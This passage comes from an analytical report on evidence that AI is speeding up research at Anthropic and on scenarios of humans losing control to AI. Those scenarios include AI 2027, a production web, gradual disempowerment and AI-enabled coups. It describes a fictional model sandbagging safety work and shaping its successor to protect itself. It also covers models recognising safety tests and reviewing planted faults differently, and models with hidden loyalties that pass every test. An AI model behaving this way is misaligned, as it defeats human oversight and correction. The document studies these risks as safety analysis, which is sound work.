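Companies also ask their employees how much AI helps them. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, its questions badly framed and its answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

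The same review criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

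By October 2026, employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted by adding emoji reactions to a message.

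METR gave these polls very little weight. It had warned in February that self-reported gains can be quite unreliable (METR, 2026). In its 2025 trial, programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that the company improves its models 12 times as fast, because experiments would still take as long to run.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

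The most thorough outside study of an AI company's records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic opened its records to METR from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. It is funded by donations, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains, though other AI companies also give it free access to their models.

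The evaluators could see records including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's test results for them.

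Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the test questions varies, gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

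The result also depends on whose models METR includes. With models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of Anthropic's measured acceleration would not be real.

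METR then combined the index with the interviews and the unpublished evidence. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the pace at which Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks had probably about doubled, compared with the 19 months before the acceleration began, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Some members disagreed. Beforehand, METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because discoveries tend to get harder and progress depends heavily on computing power.

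METR judged that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had played a large part in late 2025. This estimate is a guess informed by evidence, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. METR was confident that computing power for training had not started growing faster. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more.

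Employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and that contributions made entirely by AI were still rare but showed signs of becoming more common. METR also found no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. If the finding is right, the stricter of Whitfill and Wu's two calculations, in which a shortage of experiments soon stops progress, does not currently apply to Anthropic.

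### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any unpublished information from the report. METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the removed information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

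Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

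His argument is reasonable for methods that another company could copy. It is weaker for broad figures, such as the share of research computing that goes to AI agents. Publishing these figures would help outsiders test the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, without teaching a rival much. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid self-improvement may attract investors and alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess whether the company would have wanted to exaggerate it or play it down.

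In October Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" for further risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding shares in the company they assess. It still describes information about computing power and training as too sensitive to publish, so readers of future assessments may still not see it.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

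Before METR's assessment, most of the public evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic came from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from a graph that Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on the index than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. If the trend line changes slope at Opus 4.6, progress after that point looks more than four times as fast as before. But Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, fell back to the old trend.

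One unusually good model is weak evidence of a lasting change. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) notes that Mythos might reflect a single large increase in computing power. METR could better test this explanation because it had scores for three newer models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated 1.9, up from 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, because it included these models. With them, a lasting change looks more likely than a single jump, but nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

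METR also says that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. A new kind of model can change the rate of progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This supports METR's view that AI only partly explains the apparent acceleration in late 2025.

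Dean Ball raises a different objection in Hyperdimensional. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also need computing power to run the AI that writes code, designs experiments and analyses results. Every leading laboratory has greatly expanded the computing power it uses for this work. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind similarly observed that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

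This objection is consistent with METR's attribution, because renting chips to run Claude is a way of using AI for research, but it bears on whether the acceleration will last. If the models are becoming better researchers, the same chips will produce more research each year, but if Anthropic is mainly running many more copies, the acceleration will last only as long as spending keeps growing quickly. METR had data on Anthropic's spending on agents, but readers cannot tell from the published part of its report how much each factor contributes.

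It is also unclear how far the acceleration extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that progress on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. His claim concerns a different company and measure from METR's, so both could be right. An index built from benchmarks would rise quickly if AI became much better at solving set problems but no better at choosing which problems to work on. METR accepts that its index could overstate progress for this reason. It says the index could also understate progress, because some of the growth rates have increased again recently and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical effects.

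### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's public statements in 2026 moved gradually towards METR's conclusion. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

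METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

In September Anthropic still said it had found no sustained doubling. A few days before METR published its assessment, however, the company amended its share-offering documents to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had not always recognised past accelerations promptly and might miss future ones. The company maintained that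 no current model had crossed the threshold, although it was still evaluating the data.

In such documents, companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so a warning does not mean they expect the problem to occur. The admission about past mistakes is stronger evidence because it concerns events that have already happened.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold has already been crossed. Part of the disagreement may come from the words "attributable to AI". If AI alone must cause a doubling, a doubling of the overall rate is not quite enough. The table shows how fast progress would be with only AI's share of the increase. For example, if the overall rate is 2 and half the increase is due to AI, the adjusted rate is 1.5.

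| Overall rate compared with before | AI causes half of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

METR's central estimates are a doubling, with 80 per cent due to AI, which gives 1.8. Both numbers are very uncertain, and a small change in either would move Anthropic across the threshold of two. A safety rule that takes effect at exactly two is therefore hard to apply on time, even for a company that wants to obey it.

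The published estimates measure different things. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives the lowest firm figure for engineering.

| Estimate | What became faster | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, public report of August 2026 | Its research | Under 2 |
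| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 documentation | Growth in its models' index scores | 1.7 |
| METR, models from all developers | Growth in index scores | 1.4 |
| METR, Anthropic's models | Growth in index scores | 1.9 |
| METR, overall judgement | Improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Kwa | A researcher's output | Over 2 |
| Anthropic staff polls | Employees' own work | About 12 |

The figures are larger for an individual's working day than for the company's models. Amdahl's law predicts this if programming has become much faster and other parts of research have not.

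### Weak or strong recursion

The records support Ball's view that AI companies show plenty of weak recursion and almost no strong recursion. Claude is a major input to new models, but it does not plan and develop them on its own. Ball stresses that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. He suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, working towards objectives that managers and executives have set. What employees told METR about AI assistance supports him. Ball works for OpenAI, which would lose from a ban on using AI to improve AI, but McCandlish and METR describe the division of labour in much the same way.

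Mowshowitz is much more alarmed by the same report. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that he sees no clear bottleneck. METR's figures are not enough to support that conclusion, because a company could double its speed again by giving every researcher better assistants while people still chose the projects. But Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion offers limited reassurance, because weak recursion can produce the systems that make strong recursion possible.

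Arrangements between the two also vary widely. At one end, a researcher uses Claude to fix a bug. At the other, Claude proposes a research programme, carries it out and recommends the next model's design, and a committee approves it all after an hour's discussion. Because of that approval, the second case may not count as strong recursion, even if the committee has never rejected a proposal. Ball would presumably not accept this as real control.

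The usual company measures do not distinguish these cases, because Claude could write all of the code in either one. The share of research that Claude leads is more informative, but it does not show who chose the goals or whether human supervision changed anything. To find out, a company would have to record where each project came from, how often people rejected or redirected Claude's work, and whether they had good reasons for doing so.

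Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's first share-offering document as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Yet Anthropic says in the amended filing that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company is considering a change to its safety policy to preserve human control. Competition is therefore pushing it towards a way of developing AI that it does not yet consider safe.

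### Reviewing more code than people can read

Code review shows how people might formally keep control but lose it in practice. Before a company merges a change, an engineer who did not write it normally reads it, asks for corrections and approves or rejects it. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct Claude and review what it produces, rather than doing the work themselves.

Reviewers still catch many problems that automatic tests miss. In March 2026, METR reported on changes AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. All the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half. Maintainers care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the program, as well as whether it works.

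The amount of code makes review difficult. If each engineer merges eight times as much code and reviewers read it as carefully as before, an hour of reviewing a day becomes eight. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week, and ten contain a serious fault. Careful reviewers find eight of the ten, so two get through. The team then uses AI to merge 800 changes a week with the same rate of faults, but reviewers have no extra time. They skim each change in an eighth of the time and find a quarter of the 80 faults, so 60 get through. If the AI made half as many mistakes per change, 30 would still get through. To get back down to two without more review time, the rate of mistakes per change would have to fall to one-thirtieth of the original rate.

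These numbers are invented, and a well-run company would not spread its reviewers' attention evenly. Reviewers could skim the code for a throwaway experiment and save careful reading for software that controls an agent's permissions. But a mistake in an experiment can also do damage if researchers trust the false result and build on it.

Engineers may also lack the skill to review changes well, because programmers learn how a large system works partly by writing it. Those who have only approved changes for two years may know less about the system than the people who built it, and may struggle to recognise a dangerous change even when they have time to read it. Each approval would still carry a person's name, but the company's records would not show whether that person had understood the change or merely trusted Claude.

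Other AI systems can help with the reading and may find many faults that a tired person would miss. The human check then becomes less direct, because someone has to judge whether the reviewing system is reliable. If the author and reviewer come from the same family of models, they may also share blind spots. People who read only the AI reviewer's summary would not learn about problems that both systems missed.

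Careful reviewers can also come under pressure. When agents produce code within minutes, an engineer who spends an afternoon on one change holds up everyone else's work. Managers can weaken human review without abolishing it by expecting each person to approve more changes, and each increase may seem reasonable if nothing went wrong after the last one.

A company could measure the loss by planting known faults in its code, counting how many its reviewers caught, and removing the faults before they did harm. If reviewers caught fewer as output rose, human approval would be turning into a formality. The method may be less reliable for AI reviewers. In November 2026 METR reported that recent models are increasingly good at telling safety tests from tests of ability, often because the situation looks fake or the task looks like bait. A model that recognised a planted fault might review that change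 more carefully than ordinary code.

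## Scenarios in which people lose their influence

If human approval became a formality at AI companies, the outcome would depend on what the AI systems did and who could still stop them. Writers explore such futures through scenarios. Writing a scenario requires specifying who does what and why, which exposes weak steps that are easy to miss in a general warning. But a scenario is poor evidence of how likely its ending is. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, all ten have only an 11 per cent chance of happening. Other sequences of events might lead to the same ending, though, so a scenario can be a fair warning even if most of its details are wrong.

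### A closed research loop

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, hands its research over to AI. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and the scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research because it wants to stay ahead of its American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent. The table shows how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on better algorithms, and what its staff still do.

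| Date in the story | Speed compared with no AI | What people at OpenBrain do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Give the AI small tasks and manage it closely |
| January 2027 | 3 times | Each manage a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | 4 times | Leave coding to AI, but decide what to study |
| June 2027 | 10 times | Give general feedback; most can no longer contribute |
| September 2027 | 50 times | Barely follow the research |

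In June the best researchers still have better judgement than the AIs in some respects. But when they suggest an idea, the AIs often report that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Without people, research would go half as fast. By September the staff relate to the AIs much as a board of directors relates to a company.

The model in use by then, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. An older model monitoring Agent-4 finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety problems when random noise is added to it, as if it had been sabotaging that work. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, and a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using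 it, with DeepCent only two months behind.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals, mostly through good advice and ordinary lobbying. By 2029 most people live on a generous basic income, while leaders and managers do their jobs only as a formality. In 2030 an AI that American and Chinese systems have designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. *AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the company slows down and people stay in control.

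The story depends most on the assumption that nobody can prove what Agent-4 is doing. Agent-4 reasons in long strings of numbers that people cannot read, whereas the models of 2025 wrote out much of their reasoning in words. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that if the AIs that automate research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Clear evidence might well have changed the committee's decision, since the vote would have been a tie if one member had switched sides.

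Easing the race with China could also interrupt this chain of events. A company with a two-month lead can take a month to investigate if it trusts its estimate of the lead, and a treaty would give it longer. In the story, China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but American leaders refuse because they think they are winning. People therefore lose control through several decisions made with poor information, each of which makes the next one harder to reverse.

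A shortage of computing power is less likely to stop this sequence of events, because the scenario already includes one. OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold because they have to wait for experiments. A worse shortage would give the supervisors more time, but they would still need a way to see what the AI was doing.

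### How the predictions have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. Progress on numerical measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the other predictions were on schedule. The 65 per cent figure gives each category of measure equal weight, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally would give 75 per cent.

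One of the errors in "AI 2027" makes its scenario more worrying. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the leading American companies turned out to be within about two months of each other. A company that paused alone would therefore lose its lead sooner than in the story.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace of AI progress at 70 to 90 per cent of what they had predicted. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they calculated that at 75 per cent, AI would take over coding in mid-2027, meaning that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But they saw no sign that China had brought its leading AI projects together, which they had expected by mid-2026. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the predicted level of security, because neither was yet secure against AI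 agents.

Kokotajlo also checks the date with a simple calculation. He estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast (a gain of 1) and that it will take over coding when it makes them 20 times as fast (a gain of 19). If the gain doubles every five months, it will reach 19 in about 21 months, around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Such surveys are unreliable, but if staff consistently exaggerate the gain, this would distort the estimated doubling time less than the estimated gain itself.

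These grades cover the part of the scenario that is easiest to check. Revenue, computing power and test scores cannot show whether a future AI will have hidden goals or whether a committee will ignore the warning signs. Eli Lifland and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but never claimed it was certain, and their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that working through a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely.

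### A production web

In *AI 2027* one company and its AI do most of the damage. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. The best-known one has roughly five steps:

1. Companies adopt software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It learns to manage staff directly and eventually replaces most managers, including chief executives.
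2. Automated companies negotiate faster, so they prefer to deal with each other, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to supply each other with everything they need. Together they form the production web.
4. They replace their remaining workers, with generous pay-offs, and sell people cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow the trades, and low prices make it hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm.
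5. The companies stop needing human customers, and gradually use up or pollute the land, water and air that people need to survive.

Critch calls the force behind this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues much the same whichever people or machines carry out its parts. If one chief executive refuses to automate, a competitor takes the company's customers. This resembles Dafoe's account of military and economic competition, but Critch applies it to a future in which the competitors no longer need people. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says the structure of the market explains such failures better than the behaviour of particular firms. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether industry is likely to capture its regulators.

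The story's most important assumption is that the web can do without people as customers and owners. Companies already trade with each other on a huge scale, but most of what they make eventually goes into something a person buys. A web that produced only for itself would need somebody, or something, to keep reinvesting the profits, and shareholders might not agree to this. An automated company that served its shareholders could join the same trades, work just as efficiently and pay its profits to them. The shareholders would spend the money on food, houses and holidays, which would give other companies a reason to supply them.

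Competition is part of the answer. Suppose two companies both earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and pays the rest to its owners. After 20 years the first company is 38 times its original size and the second about seven times. Over time, companies whose owners take the least out come to make up most of the economy.

The second company's owners would still be richer than when they started, so this alone would not ruin them. They would be in danger if faster-growing companies outbid them for land and energy, or polluted the air and nobody could stop it. Making each company obey its shareholders would not prevent the pollution, because most of the victims would own shares in other companies or in none.

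A government could stop this process without understanding every trade. Automated factories need land, electricity and minerals, and officials can ration or tax these much more easily than they can audit millions of contracts between machines. But officials would have to act while they still controlled the police and the courts, and in this scenario they have little reason to act early because goods are plentiful and cheap.

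Critch developed the scenario in 2023 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In their version, people fail to agree on when and how much to slow down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes this version. Critch and Russell call regulatory foresight and coordination the key to prevention. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to their extinction. He based this figure on personal judgement, not a model.

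### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues offer a more general explanation of how people could lose their influence. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. People achieve part of this deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest happens because institutions cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that runs without people.

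Even selfish rulers have had reasons to keep most of their people alive, because a ruler who lets farmers starve loses the harvest and an unpaid army may change sides. As industry became more complicated, rulers also had reasons to educate their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

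The chain that leads to gradual disempowerment is simple:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more roles.
2. Managers, officials and consumers choose it, because anyone who refuses falls behind.
3. Institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.
4. People try to use the influence they still have in one area to protect themselves in another, but they are losing influence there too.
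5. They can no longer reverse the change, and may eventually struggle to meet their basic needs.

None of these steps needs a sudden advance in AI or a machine that plots against people.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People can buy coffee because they earn money, and companies sell coffee because people can buy it. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and companies would sell less to them.

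Employers would also have reasons other than the quality of the work to switch to AI. They pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for AI, and they can copy an AI in minutes, whereas training a person takes years. Students and companies may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people less competitive even before the AI arrived. Wages might not give an early warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete.

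Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less of what the economy does. In the absolute kind, they cannot afford necessities, perhaps because automated companies have bid up the price of land and energy. Absolute disempowerment can follow relative disempowerment, and most people might see little reason to object during the first stage.

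Kulveit and colleagues argue that cultural beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them on. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, so an idea could spread without doing its human followers any good. Their small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

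This case is the weakest evidence of the three, since people found Sydney entertaining and helped spread it. A comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America illustrates the worry better. Some produce more art and have wider audiences than ever, but they have little influence over the countries around them. Human culture could flourish in the same way while AI shaped most of what people read and believed.

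States depend on people for money and for the use of force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on people's work and spends 15 on schools and hospitals. If neglecting these services made people a quarter less productive, the government would lose 20 dollars, so it gains by funding them. If only 10 dollars came from people's work and the rest from automated companies, the same neglect would lose it 2.50 dollars, and a government that cared only about revenue would stop funding schools and hospitals. Real governments also care about votes and their citizens' welfare, but they would have little financial reason to look after people.

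Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources. These governments tax their citizens little, so citizens take less part in politics, and the state can spend its wealth on keeping the army and the elite loyal. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969 and remains one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed many countries over time and found in 2011 that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian.

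The exceptions suggest that strong institutions can survive when a state stops depending on its citizens in one way. But Norway still needs Norwegians as teachers, soldiers and engineers, whereas an AI-powered state might need its citizens for almost nothing. It could also predict and break up protests, and its automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

### How the three reinforce each other

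Kulveit and colleagues argue that power passes between institutions whether or not it helps people, so the state may not restrain companies, and public opinion may not restrain the state. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win weaker rules, and use the extra profits to lobby again.

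Trying to fix one institution can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people have enough to live on, but they depend on the state for it while the state no longer depends on their taxes. The state could threaten to cut off critics, who would have nothing to withhold in return. If voters are given more power over the state to prevent this, manipulating public opinion can do more harm.

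### Whether people could protect themselves

The argument's most important assumption is that institutions serve people mainly because the institutions need them. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and still treated them with great cruelty, so dependence does not guarantee good treatment. Modern states also look after many people whose work they will never need. Kulveit and colleagues reply with the more modest claim that dependence sets a limit, because a system that cannot meet basic human needs eventually collapses. They do not claim that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone. Losing the limit that dependence sets would still be very serious.

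Ownership might protect people who do not work, since shareholders receive dividends without having a job. Kulveit and colleagues counter this with an example from the writer Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, because owning the old sources of wealth did not give them control of the new ones. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence for a loss of relative power than for poverty. A larger problem is that many people own almost nothing, and they would need to get a share of the wealth while they still had the influence to demand it.

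Voting may offer better protection. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to lose some of their meaning as politicians come to rely on AI to write, explain and advise on laws. They also expect governments to find it easier to take rights away. Pensioners' votes have helped protect them in countries that still need most of their citizens and where most workers expect to retire, but no country has tested whether votes would protect people when hardly anyone works.

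AI itself might represent people. Everyone could have an assistant that reads proposed laws, negotiates for them and warns them when they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues consider such delegates worth developing, but argue that it is not enough for each AI to do what its user wants. An honest assistant might correctly tell a manager that she will lose her business unless she replaces her staff with AI. If every manager gets the same advice and follows it, the staff lose their jobs, and the managers may later lose theirs.

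The reply is strong if assistants only advise one person at a time. It is weaker if they can also help people reach agreements and check that others keep them, because everyone who would lose from the overall result would have a reason to sign. In that case, much depends on whether ordinary people's assistants are as capable as those of large companies, which can afford far more computing power.

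Governments could also regulate the competition that drives the process. They could require human decisions in courts and armies, tax AI revenue, or stop AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Every rule that keeps a slower or more expensive person in a job gives somebody a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues quote the conclusion of a 2024 study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This objection applies only while the competition continues. If the leading powers agreed on similar rules, none would fall behind the others by obeying them.

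Any lasting source of influence that did not depend on people's usefulness could therefore break the chain. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for creating one.

### When a few people bypass everyone else

Unlike gradual disempowerment, which no one plans, a coup is deliberate and could happen faster. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in their report *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

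Anyone seizing power has always needed helpers, who can refuse orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted against martial law, and it ended within hours. Automated troops would have carried out the order unless somebody had designed them to refuse it.

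The scenario begins when AI becomes good enough to replace soldiers, officials and engineers. A political leader, a general or the head of an AI company then gains control of systems that will help with a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only him.
- Somebody at an AI company secretly trains its models to be loyal to her. They pass every test, and she uses them after the army or the government has adopted them.
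- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons.

In one scenario, a group uses advanced AI systems to weaken its opponents, takes control of the government and then relies on AI to run the country. Most people lose their influence all at once, because the new rulers do not need them as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. The rulers are then unlikely to give that influence back, because of the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

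Closed research loops, in which AI does nearly all the work, make secret loyalty more dangerous. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to its successors with few people in a position to notice, whereas some of the thousands of people who might otherwise build a model may notice that a colleague has tampered with its training. The story of OpenBrain shows how exclusive access might also come about. The company keeps its best models secret, and the White House prepares a plan to give it the data centres of other American companies, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

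The most important assumption is that AI can replace the human cooperation a coup needs, including that of the people who maintain the weapons and keep the electricity running. Until it can, people will still be able to stop a coup by striking or refusing to cooperate. The coup would also fail if the AI refused to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that developers train models not to assist with coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. They also wanted governments to buy from several suppliers, so that no single person could control all the systems an army depends on.

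A democracy might give its army to machines that obey one person without openly deciding to. Military rivals could push it to automate one unit at a time, and the head of state may already be the army's lawful commander.

Teaching a machine which orders to refuse would also be difficult. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law under certain conditions, so a system that obeyed every formally valid order might have helped Yoon. If the system had instead decided for itself whether the conditions applied, it would have been making a constitutional judgement that normally belongs to courts and lawmakers.

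### Which scenarios need misaligned AI

Misalignment has a different role in each scenario.

| Scenario | Does it need misaligned AI? | Who or what gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed research loop | Yes, for the ending in which AI takes over | The AI systems |
| Production web | Partly: the companies' software has goals that nobody fully understands, but pollution and competition can do harm without this | Automated companies |
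| Gradual disempowerment | No | Nobody in particular, or whoever owns the AI |
| AI-enabled coup | No: it needs AI that obeys the wrong people | A small group |

Reliably aligning AI with its developers' intentions would remove the main danger in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's staff might still lose their jobs and their understanding of the research, and everyone else would depend on the intentions of the company and the government committee. Such alignment would also make a coup easier, because a leader could trust automated troops completely. It would help against gradual disempowerment only if people used their obedient AI systems to reach agreements with each other as well as to compete.

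Measures against one scenario can make another more likely. Putting all advanced AI under a single authority would end the race that led the committee to keep using Agent-4, but it would also give that authority the exclusive access that a coup requires. Spreading AI among many companies makes a coup harder but strengthens the competition that drives the production web.

Training AI to refuse illegal orders from its developers also protects against a coup, but it makes misalignment harder to detect. If the AI disobeyed an order, the developers would have to work out whether it was following the law or pursuing a goal of its own.

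## Evidence from work and everyday use

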